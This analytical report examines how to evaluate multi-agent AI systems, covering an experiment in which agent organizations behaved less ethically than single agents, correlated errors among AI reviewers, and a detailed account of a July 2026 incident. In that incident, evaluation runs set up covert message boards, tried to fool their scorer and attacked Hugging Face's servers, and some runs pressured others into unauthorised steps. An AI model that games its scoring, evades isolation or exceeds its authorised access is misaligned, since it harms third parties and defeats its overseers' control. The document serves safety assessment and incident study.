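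In the other two tasks, a project manager divided programming work among coders, who approved each other's changes. One was to build a news recommender from data in which false articles attracted more views. The other was to write a policy for treating possible sepsis in intensive care, where treatment cost about eight times as much as discharge. The researchers ran the finished programs and counted the false articles or the missed cases of sepsis. They repeated each consulting task 15 times and each programming task 50 times.

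With Claude Opus 4.1, the organizations scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents on average. According to a blog post by Shen and colleagues with the same title, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics on the bank's request, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the organization scored 0.8 and 0.35. Part of the ethics gap exists because single agents refused more often, and a refusal gets a high ethics score. Excluding refusals reduced the gap across the consulting tasks from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the graders' 1-to-7 scale. People who rated 74 proposals without knowing their source also gave the single agent's proposals higher marks, 0.72 against 0.38. Only one person rated each proposal, and the ratings agreed only moderately with the graders' scores, so the direction of the gap is more certain than its size.

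The gap also depended on the model. This table gives the organization's ethics score minus the single agent's, on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting (ten tasks) | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News recommender | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |

Sonnet 4 produced gaps similar to those of Opus 4.1. The two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap. Single agents on GPT-4.1 already scored low on ethics, and organizations on GPT-5-mini often failed to format their emails correctly. The revised title's claim that AI organizations "can be" less aligned fits these results better than the original "are".

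All five models date from 2025, so the numbers may not carry over to current models. But the table is still a good reason to test the whole product. The upgrade to Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap in two settings and left it unchanged in the third, where the single agent's ethics score improved most. Someone who tested only single agents would probably have expected the gap to narrow most in that third setting.

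*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) offers a suitable test of the coder and reviewer as a whole. It measures whether the final program is correct, and separately counts the faults the reviewer fixes and the working code it breaks. Developers rarely publish such tests for larger groups. In August 2026, Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, found only two examples in system cards (the reports developers publish about their models): some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5 and a business simulation called Vending Bench Arena.

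### Several agents or a divided task

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't establish that having several agents makes a system less ethical. The single consultant had the whole request in one context, along with a list of roles and an instruction to simulate a discussion between them. In the organization, each context had a narrower job and read only the emails that reached it.

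The transcripts suggest that this division mattered. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those that made financial projections or searched the web did their work without raising any. Some agents ignored the emails that raised concerns and then stopped writing to the senders. In one run of the news task, one agent wrote in the documentation that the system should minimise misinformation, while another, working separately, wrote code that ranked articles with high misinformation scores higher. Neither had seen the other's work. False articles made up 88% of the top 50 recommendations, compared with 20% in the matching single-agent run.

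The argument by Xu and colleagues implies that the number of contexts can't lower the ethics scores by itself, because one conversation could play every role if all the roles read the full history. If changing the number lowers the scores, the cause must be an accompanying change in the instructions, the information or the order of work.

A better experiment would therefore compare three versions with the same model and the same total number of tokens:

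1. One context does the whole task with all the information.
2. Several roles do separate sub-tasks in a fixed order, and each reads the full request and all earlier work.
3. The same roles do the same sub-tasks in the same order, but each reads only its own instructions and the messages sent to it.

If the ethics score drops from the first version to the second, narrow instructions are enough to cause the problem. If it drops only in the third, the cause is missing information. Shen and colleagues compared something close to the first version with something close to the third. Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*, a blog post on a similar experiment, reports that a single agent given the same scenario and random seeds did not drift as the group had. Both comparisons change the task and the information together, so neither can separate their effects.

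The effect of an organization's size is weak evidence that dividing the work causes most of the harm. In the programming tasks with Opus 4.1, single agents had an ethics score of about 0.95, while organizations of two, four and eight agents all scored between about 0.75 and 0.85, so most of the drop came when the work was first divided. With Opus 4.5, scores kept falling as the organization grew, though agents in a larger team usually have narrower jobs as well. Shen and colleagues also sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents and found that size and structure had little effect compared with the share of agents whose prompts told them to ignore ethics.

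I don't think this evidence rules out other causes, such as extra rounds of revision aimed at the business goal.

 

The division of the task and its information is the most likely explanation, but only a test of the second version could settle it. If information is missing, the developer can fix the problem by sending every role the full request. If narrow instructions alone can cause it, the developer has to rewrite the sub-tasks or make one context responsible for the whole task.

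### What three reviewers are worth

Suppose the developer adds two more reviewers to the product. Each of the three misses 10% of faults, and a fault reaches the user only if all three miss it.

| How the reviewers err | Calculation | Faults that all three miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Always together | 0.1 | 10% |
| Independently in half the cases, together in the other half | 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.1 | 5.05% |

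Out of 1,000 faults, 1 reaches the user in the first case, 100 in the second and about 50 in the third. Compared with using one reviewer, adding two more cuts the number of missed faults by a factor of 100 if the reviewers err independently, but only by about half in the mixed case.

Researchers usually report how often errors coincide as a correlation, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for errors that always occur together. In the mixed case, any two reviewers both miss 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 5.5% of faults, so the correlation is

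(0.055 − 0.1²) / (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5

Recent models come close to this figure on at least one task. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. On 400 pairs from a benchmark called RewardBench, the judges were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, which, given that correlation, must be a figure for pairs. To express the loss, Hossain and colleagues use the effective number of judges,

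n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ the average correlation. Here it is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4. They warn that this number measures independent information and doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

The correlation between pairs of reviewers also doesn't determine how often all three miss the same fault. If each reviewer misses 10% of faults and the correlation between any two is 0.56, both reviewers in a pair miss the same fault about 6.04% of the time, so all three do so at most 6.04% of the time. The minimum is 2 × 6.04 − 10 ≈ 2.1%, because the faults that one reviewer misses along with at least one of the others can't exceed the 10% that this reviewer misses in total. Even this minimum is about 20 times the 0.1% expected for independent reviewers.

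Using models from different companies did not make errors less correlated on RewardBench. The average correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between frontier judges and small open models, but an independent reviewer is of limited use if it is much less accurate. The small models were right only about two thirds of the time, and a majority vote of six frontier and five small judges was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges alone.

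Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the benchmark. If the reference answer is wrong, three good judges will all disagree with it, and the researchers will record a shared error. When judges err on only about 8% of pairs, a few wrong reference answers could noticeably raise the correlation. Hossain and colleagues tested their ten open-model judges for random errors in the reference answers and found little effect, but those judges make far more errors of their own.

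Other studies point the same way, though they measure different things.

- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on how one sentence bears on another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicted fewer than one. Each model erred on 28–36% of items, so the numbers don't transfer to reviewers who miss 10%.
- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models were both wrong on one set of multiple-choice questions, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice would give a third. More accurate models agreed more often.
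- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Surprising events mislead every forecaster, but the paper puts the usual figure for people at only 0.1 to 0.3.

Extra reviewers can still help. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) had coding agents write several versions of the same program and found that a majority vote among three versions improved reliability on average, even though their faults were correlated. A separate context can help even when the model is the same. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a model that reviewed work in a fresh session did better than one that reviewed it twice in the session that had produced it. A different model may help further, but it usually differs in ability as well as independence, a confound that *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) acknowledges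 in its own comparison of reviewers.

The assessor should therefore measure how often the actual reviewers all miss the same fault. Out of 400 planted faults, independent reviewers would all miss about 0.4 on average, compared with about 20 in the mixed case, so even a modest test can distinguish the two. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, which is a reason to include faults from past incidents. Each reviewer should also give its verdict before seeing the others', since a reviewer that reads two approvals may simply agree.

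### Two ways to miscount

An assessor who counts several agents as one can overlook conflict between them. If the coder wants approval and the reviewer wants sound code, an assessor who describes the product as one agent that "wants working fixes" has no reason to check whether the coder reports its doubts. The assessor may also assume that whatever one context knows is available to the others. That was false in the news task, where the context that wrote the documentation and the one that wrote the ranking code had different ideas of the goal.

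The same mistake can hide diffused responsibility, where each agent leaves a problem for another to handle. In another run of the news task, one coder devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second coder to approve it. The second had written a more balanced algorithm itself, but approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer may make each agent less careful, because each assumes that alignment is someone else's job. The transcripts show that the check failed, but they are weaker evidence for this explanation, because the second coder may only have been following a narrow instruction to see whether the tests passed.

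Counting one agent as several creates the opposite problems. The single consultant in the experiment wrote a discussion between members of an imaginary firm. A reader who took each member for an agent might believe that several parties had checked the proposal, when every line came from one context. Readers could make a similar mistake about three calls to the same reviewer with the same prompt.

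This second mistake can also make ordinary reasoning look like a conspiracy. Suppose the coder's context fills up, and its summary includes the note "skip the slow tests until the end". Someone who counts the contexts before and after the summary as two agents may report that one secretly told the other to skip tests. By the test of private state, there is only one agent, and it is reminding itself of its plan. A note to hide failed tests from the user would be a serious problem under either count, but the assessor could report it as deception of the user without proving collusion.

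The two mistakes call for different assumptions when evidence is missing. If a safety claim relies on independent checks, the assessor should treat the checkers as one agent until a test shows otherwise. If it relies on shared knowledge or a shared goal, the assessor should treat the contexts as several agents. One report may therefore use both counts for the same system, which is fine as long as the assessor states which claim each count supports. The drawback is that the assessor will sometimes demand tests that turn out to be unnecessary.

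### Reading what passes between contexts

One argument for dividing a system into several contexts is that people can inspect it more easily. When contexts communicate through code, the code can save an exact copy of every message. An investigator can search the messages, change one and run the system again. Developers can record a model's activations too, but nobody can yet read those reliably. Shen and colleagues could see that agents ignored ethical concerns because the concerns were in emails. If a single context had dismissed the same concerns without writing them down, they would not have appeared in the transcript.

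The advantage is smaller than it first appears, because a single agent's tool calls also pass through code and many models write out much of their reasoning. In the consulting tasks, the single agents almost always discussed ethics explicitly. Each context in a divided system also still does most of its processing inside the model, so its messages don't necessarily show why it sent them.

Readable text can also be false. An assessor who checked only the documentation in the news task would have concluded that the team was limiting misinformation, so the assessor has to compare what agents write with what their code does. The number of messages is another difficulty, because 16 agents that each email all the others send 16 × 15 = 240 messages per round.

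Messages between agents may also become harder for people to read. Anderson warns that this could happen when agents are trained to cooperate within limits on tokens and turns, because such training rewards efficient communication. Systems that pass caches instead of text lose much of that readability from the start.

Finally, splitting a context to make its reasoning visible can cause new failures. The developer gains a readable message at each boundary but may lose whatever the message leaves out. If the aim is only to inspect the work, keeping better records of one context is probably safer than splitting it.

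### Analysing the parts and the whole

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, provide a method for organisations that control all the agents they use. The assessor first matches the system to one of four typical settings: a single agent, an orchestrator with specialised delegates, a group that works on one problem without central control, or a network of agents with separate lasting tasks. The setting helps to identify which of six failure modes deserve most attention:

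- An error by one agent spreads because others build on it.
- Agents lose or misread information when they communicate.
- Agents on similar models fail on the same inputs.
- Agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently.
- An agent makes wrong assumptions about what another knows or wants.
- Agents pursue their own objectives in ways that make the overall result worse.

Reid and colleagues associate a single agent only with the first, and a network of agents with separate tasks with all six. They include the single-agent setting because every larger system inherits its members' weaknesses. This is a good reason to analyse both the individual agents and the whole system. Testing the agents finds weaknesses that any system built from them would inherit, and testing the system finds those created by the way the agents are arranged.

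Anderson reaches a similar conclusion from recent incidents, including the one at OpenAI in July 2026. He argues that safety properties often fail to carry over from members to groups, and that instances of a model may go wrong together when they meet the same trigger. He also notes that a group that behaves worse than its members can be described either as members made worse by contact with the group or as an agent with worse aims of its own. An assessor can partly tell these apart by running a copy of one member's context in isolation. If the copy still behaves badly, contact has changed that member, but if it behaves well, the harm depends on how the parts work together.

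The two levels are most useful together. Suppose the coder alone leaves a security hole in 4% of its fixes, and the reviewer alone misses 10% of the holes in a standard test set. If the reviewer also missed 10% of the coder's holes, 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.4% of finished fixes would contain one. But the assessor tests the whole product and finds holes in 3%. Both parts still do as well on their separate tests, so the assessor has to examine how they interact.

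The extract is one possible cause. If the rate falls to 0.5% when the script sends the reviewer the coder's full history, the reviewer was missing information, and the developer should change the extraction step. If the rate stays near 3%, the coder and the reviewer probably fail to notice the same faults, and a reviewer with different training is worth trying. Retraining the coder would lower the rate in either case, but the check would stay weak for other faults.

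More generally, the combination of results suggests where to begin.

| Parts tested alone | Whole product | Where to look first | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fails | Information lost between contexts, narrow sub-tasks, shared errors, conflicting goals, or selection by code | Change what the code passes on, how it divides the work, or who checks it |
| One fails | Passes | The part that compensates for the failure | Fix the weak part, or record the dependence and retest when either part changes |
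| One fails | Fails | The failing part, then the check that should have caught it | Change its model, prompt or tools, and repair the check |
| Pass | Passes | Conditions that the tests left out | Extend the tests before wider use |

The best place to repair a failure may not be where it started. Reid and colleagues describe an imaginary manufacturer whose forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". The purchasing agent accepts the number and places rush orders for materials. The error starts in the forecasting agent, whose developer could try to improve how it reads charts. But a few lines of code that compare each forecast with last year's sales would stop this error and many others, whichever agent made them.

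Shen and colleagues largely leave open which repair to use. Their introduction mentions experiments in which simple reviews failed to close the ethics gap, but the paper presents no results from them. It proposes organization-level constraints for future work. Since agents tended to drop requirements that their instructions left out, a developer could start by writing the ethical requirement into every sub-task. This takes little effort, but the developer would have to test whether it works.

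No single test of the whole system is conclusive either. Reid and colleagues recommend combining simulations, records of real use, comparisons with a baseline and deliberate attempts to make the system fail. The single agent from the first version of the control experiment is a natural baseline. Reid and colleagues also advise exposing the system to real consequences only in stages and retesting any agent after a software update. The Opus 4.5 results are a reason to retest the whole product too, because the same update nearly removed the gap in the consulting tasks but left it at full size in the news recommender.

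## A worked case: OpenAI's agents and the shared message board, July 2026

The developer of the coder and the reviewer chose what each would receive from the other. In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of runs that it meant to keep apart, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. Three days later, hundreds of them were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

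The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote it with a colleague from Redwood Research after six days of work at OpenAI. OpenAI published its own account the same day, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report.

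### From a request for help to an attack

The runs were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw. Some of the tasks are impossible. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Runs stuck on tasks like these often started looking for ways to cheat.

Each run had its own isolated computing environment but could install software from a package repository that OpenAI hosted. On the evening of 8 July, one run found that other runs were using the same repository and left a request for help there. Within hours, more than 50 runs were exchanging messages. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 unsolved ones.

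The runs on this message board were looking for a general way to make the scorer accept a false solution. They wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they had found their answers, so this work could not have improved their scores. Some runs tried to find information about the scorer on Hugging Face, and on 11 July, after one of them found a way to read files there, hundreds of others joined in. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Many runs, including all the main coordinators of the attack, ended early on 12 July for reasons METR couldn't determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

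### Five counts of the same incident

| Count | What it counts | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| One | The group as a whole | An interpretation of how the runs behaved |
| Two | The models mainly involved | Transcripts and OpenAI's identification of the models |
| Roughly 700 | Runs that joined the attack | An AI classifier's reading of the transcripts |
| Roughly 1,200 | Runs that used the board | A text search of the transcripts |
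| Tens of thousands | Runs that OpenAI launched for the test | OpenAI's figures, some of which it withheld |

METR treats one run as one agent, and many news reports repeated its numbers. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted the new figure with an earlier belief that there had been "one or two agents". Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* said the runs had built an organization. OpenAI wrote of an "amorphous collective" but added that it was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

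The figure of 1,200 is better supported than the figure of 700. A search for the board's address found 1,196 transcripts, and METR could link 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to a run in its collection. The figure of 700 depends on what the classifier counted as taking part, which included preparatory work such as looking for exposed passwords.

OpenAI's use of the word "instance" shows how easy it is to miscount agents. Its technical report attributes the main chain of break-ins to "an instance" of one model. But in METR's timeline, one run found the passwords and the way to read files, and a different run was the first to execute commands on Hugging Face's servers.

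### Who needs which count

The number of runs hardly matters to anyone seeking compensation, because one company operated all of them. An engineer trying to prevent a repeat should start with the two models. About 95% of the runs in the attack used an internal research model, and about 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. Sol accounts for 122 of the 1,196 transcripts from the board, or about 10%. If these figures are comparable, roughly 35 of the 122 Sol runs joined the attack (29%), compared with roughly 665 of the 1,074 runs on the research model (62%). The difference may come from the weights, but the runs also had different budgets and started at different times.

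OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and it believes the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation of that training. It has since locked away the model's weights. In a test OpenAI built after the incident, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model used ChatGPT's harness and system prompt. An engineer who only counted the two models would therefore miss a large part of the cause.

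A safety investigator has to explain why the runs acted as they did, and so has to count agents by their information and goals. The number of companies or models involved doesn't provide that count.

### What each run kept to itself

Under Goldberg's test of private state, the runs on the board easily count as separate agents, about 1,200 in all. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, but other runs could read only what a run posted. The board held about 63,000 messages, not counting files, an average of roughly 53 short notes per run.

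The handover from the board's founder to a successor may be an exception. About ten hours after the first message, a new run arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder, which called itself PHASEONE10841, decided that the newcomer should take over its research and sent it a compressed file of notes. The newcomer named itself PHASEONE[big] (METR replaced part of the name) and began to organise work for hundreds of other runs.

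The founder and the successor were two agents, because each held private state while the other was active. The founder kept working that day and later tested a technique that other runs had posted. The handoff resembles a run that continues from its own summary, since both runs used their notes to carry on one project. But the successor had begun its own work before it received the notes, so it would not have been a simple continuation even if the founder had stopped at once.

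Resets make the boundary of a run less clear. Some computing environments crashed and returned a run to an earlier state, but its messages stayed on the board. One run found messages there that it had written but didn't remember. There was still only one agent at that moment, but part of its memory survived only on the board, where every other run could read it.

It also wasn't obvious at first that a name on the board referred to one run. METR's researchers thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, and learned on their third visit that it was part of a run's name. The runs also had trouble identifying each other. After one run accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, at least 19 runs published digital keys and signed a total of 429 messages. Like the keys in the A-corp proposal, these signatures connected a message to a particular AI, but they didn't connect it to a responsible human.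 At least one run acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### The repository as a channel

The repository stored text and listed it by rules that didn't change with the results, so it was a mechanism and doesn't count as an agent. It is still essential to understanding the incident. OpenAI had installed it to supply software, so anyone who listed the system's communication channels from its design would probably have left it out.

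The way the board listed entries affected what the runs read. The usual tool showed entries in reverse alphabetical order, which METR believes is why the runs began their messages with "zz". When the list became too long to read comfortably, some runs created personal mailboxes. Code written by the runs also posted messages. More than 3,000 messages came from automatic logs, and a script could keep posting after its run had apparently ended, so someone who judged only by activity might have counted a script as a live agent.

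OpenAI accidentally showed that removing one channel was not enough to keep the runs apart. Runs had used an earlier version of the repository to exchange messages since May. On 6 July, after an outage, OpenAI replaced the repository, which erased those messages. Within about two days, new runs had created two more boards. The first was about five hours older than the main one, whose founder didn't know about it. A few runs also exchanged files through outside services.

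The old board may also have affected the model through training, and erasing the board would not undo that. According to OpenAI's technical report, the research model was in training while runs were using the board. If training rewarded runs that benefited from it, the model could have learned to look for other runs. Nobody has shown how much this contributed, but a list of channels between runs should include training as well as software.

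### What the messages could merge

OpenAI scored each run on its own task, so the runs lacked the common payoff that the free-communication result requires. Many of them still shared a means to their separate ends, because a general way to fool the scorer would have helped every run with an impossible task. That gave them a good reason to cooperate, but it didn't settle which of them should take the risks.

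The runs shared information in time to affect some decisions but not others. One run proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the others to consent or veto. Another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first gave up the idea. For this decision, the two behaved much like a single agent that had thought of both the plan and the objection. Another time, a run announced a riskier step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. None replied, and the run went ahead. A run with a decisive objection would have had almost no chance to share it, so for that decision the runs count as several agents.

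Some messages changed a run's behaviour without giving it new facts. OpenAI describes a run that hesitated to execute unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another run then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. The sender had no more right to give permission than the receiver did. A monitor that tracked only the facts passed between runs would have missed the importance of this message.

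### Signs of a single purpose

METR identified 533 runs that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of them soon joined it. By that afternoon, roughly 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack. A single common goal would explain the group's quick change of direction well.

However, the 533 were runs that had already found the board and stayed there. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 runs, those on the board made up at most 6% of the total. Some of the 533 may also have joined only briefly. The figure is evidence about the group on the board, but much weaker evidence about how a new run would behave.

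The runs also divided the work. Some looked for passwords, others built tools, and a few assigned tasks or kept track of shared equipment. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that one run of similar ability probably could not have reached even with far more time, though it says this is hard to know without further experiments. Separate agents can specialise too, as the 45 instances in Anthropic's search for vulnerabilities did, so dividing the work is good evidence that the runs cooperated but only weak evidence that they formed a single agent.

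Several runs carried out experiments that could crash their environment or make their own task impossible to pass, so that others could learn from the result. This behavior is harder to explain if each run was a self-interested individual. One run had a very large budget left when others urged it to end its run for such an experiment. It hesitated, then concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

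That reasoning also weakens the case for unity. The run thought it had already disqualified itself by seeing an answer obtained by cheating, so it believed it was giving up little. Many other volunteers thought the same or were about to run out of budget. Run 49903, which had more to lose, proposed one of these experiments and prepared its own version, but deleted it minutes before submitting because it thought the risk to its task outweighed the benefit. This is only one case, but it is what we would expect from an agent that helps others when it has little to lose.

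The runs' stated motives fit this interpretation. METR had AI agents label the reasoning of 100 runs that joined during the busiest hour, giving each run every label that applied.

| Motive for joining the attack | Runs out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| An assignment from another run, or a division of labour | 25 |
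| Helping other runs or the group | 21 |

Almost every run had a reason connected with its own task, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others. These labels are rough, because the researchers had no time to check them in detail. They also found very little explicit trade and noticed no run that accepted help while steering others towards its own task. Most runs gave information away, so a general inclination to help other runs probably mattered too.

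### Signs of separate agents

No single run directed the group. PHASEONE[big] sent hundreds of assignments, but METR estimates that these were only about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was closer to 20% on 9 July and had fallen to about 5% by 11 July, when other runs were coordinating the attack. In a random sample of 30 runs, 9 had received assignments that originated with PHASEONE[big], directly or through other runs. Because the sample was small, the true share of runs could be between about 15% and 50%. A run that received an assignment also didn't necessarily carry it out.

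These figures show that the group was not one orchestrator with 1,200 subagents. It could still have been a unit without a leader, since an ant colony can work as a unit even though no ant assigns the tasks.

Much of the work was duplicated, and PHASEONE[big] complained about this. Two runs separately invented personal mailboxes, about five hours apart. Duplication is evidence that the runs lacked each other's information, but it isn't evidence that they had different goals, since one forgetful player could also do the same job twice.

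Conflicts and pressure between runs are better evidence about their goals. OpenAI quotes a message in which one run complained that another's programs were blocking a shared queue and that the other run had ignored requests to pause them. In METR's account, a run that had promised to risk its task tried to put this off for two hours. A second run told it that it had nothing to lose, that the result would "save hundreds", and that it should honour its commitment. The first run appears to have given in. If both had cared only about the group's success, the benefit to hundreds of runs should have been a sufficient argument, but the second run also argued that the first had little to lose itself.

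Some runs rejected the group's aim. OpenAI quotes several that read the board, recognised the attack as unethical and refused to take part. Others took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. An analyst who counts agents by their goals has to count these runs separately from the attackers, even though they used the same board and models.

The evidence best supports describing the runs as a large coalition of separate agents that shared an intermediate goal and a habit of cooperating. For some decisions, parts of the coalition came close to acting as a single agent. The runs' shared mistake about the scorer doesn't change this description, because separate agents could make the same mistake if they had similar weights and read the same messages, as these runs did. Some had also read the same research paper.

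Nobody has tested this description by changing the system and running it again. The closest thing to a test came early on 12 July, when the eleven runs that an AI classifier had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators were all gone. Activity fell sharply, as it would if the group depended on them. But it could also have fallen because many ordinary runs ended at the same time, or because the attack had produced little that helped anyone fool the scorer.

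### How far to trust the record

The total of more than 70,000 messages and files is based on about 1.2 million entries on the board. There are far more entries because the runs split most files into many pieces. A second count, based on the transcripts, gave about 110,000 messages, but METR thinks it included duplicates and failed attempts to post. Neither count covers everything the runs exchanged elsewhere.

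The larger problem is that humans could read only a small part of the material, so METR's researchers gave most of the reading and classification to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the run it was reading, and they warn that it may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the runs were. That would make the group look more unified than it was. They noticed no specific case of the model deliberately deceiving them, but could not rule it out.

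The simpler findings, such as the number of runs on the board, depend less on the model's judgement than the findings about motives and leadership do. Anyone using the incident as evidence for a single collective agent would be relying on the findings about motives and leadership.

### What each count would have hidden

Parts of the incident make sense only if an analyst reads each run's transcript alongside the messages from other runs. In one transcript, a run uses a stolen password that it never searched for. In another, a run with plenty of budget left takes a step that could destroy its own environment.

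METR's investigation had this problem at first. On their second visit, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. They identified many of the board's customs but remained very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. Once they had a nearly complete set, they could match the writers of messages with their readers and reconstruct the projects.

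Single runs also give a poor estimate of what a group can do. If each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a usable password, an assessor who tests 100 isolated runs has about a 90% chance of seeing none of them find one. Among 1,200 runs, there is about a 70% chance that at least one will, and it can then share the password with all the others through the message board.

Monitoring single runs could still have raised the alarm. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be optimistic because the company made it after the incident, knowing what had happened. Staff may also fail to recognise what an alert means. On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's staff to a test whose runs were using the repository as a message board, and they advised that there was no need to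 stop the test.

Treating the group as one agent would have hidden the refusals, the vetoes and the arguments over who should take risks, all of which are points where a developer can intervene. OpenAI now plans to train its models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, which might have helped the run that accepted the "GO" message. If the group had been one agent, it would have written that message itself, and there would have been no outside instruction to distrust.

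A search of all the transcripts found only three to six runs that considered alerting a human, and none that did so. Most of the others apparently never thought of it, so it would also be misleading to say that a single agent decided to keep the attack secret. Still, an assessor could not safely have counted on 1,200 independent chances of a warning. If each run had independently had even a 0.5% chance of reporting the attack, at least one report would have been almost certain (99.8%). There was none, so either the chance was much lower or the runs tended to stay silent together.
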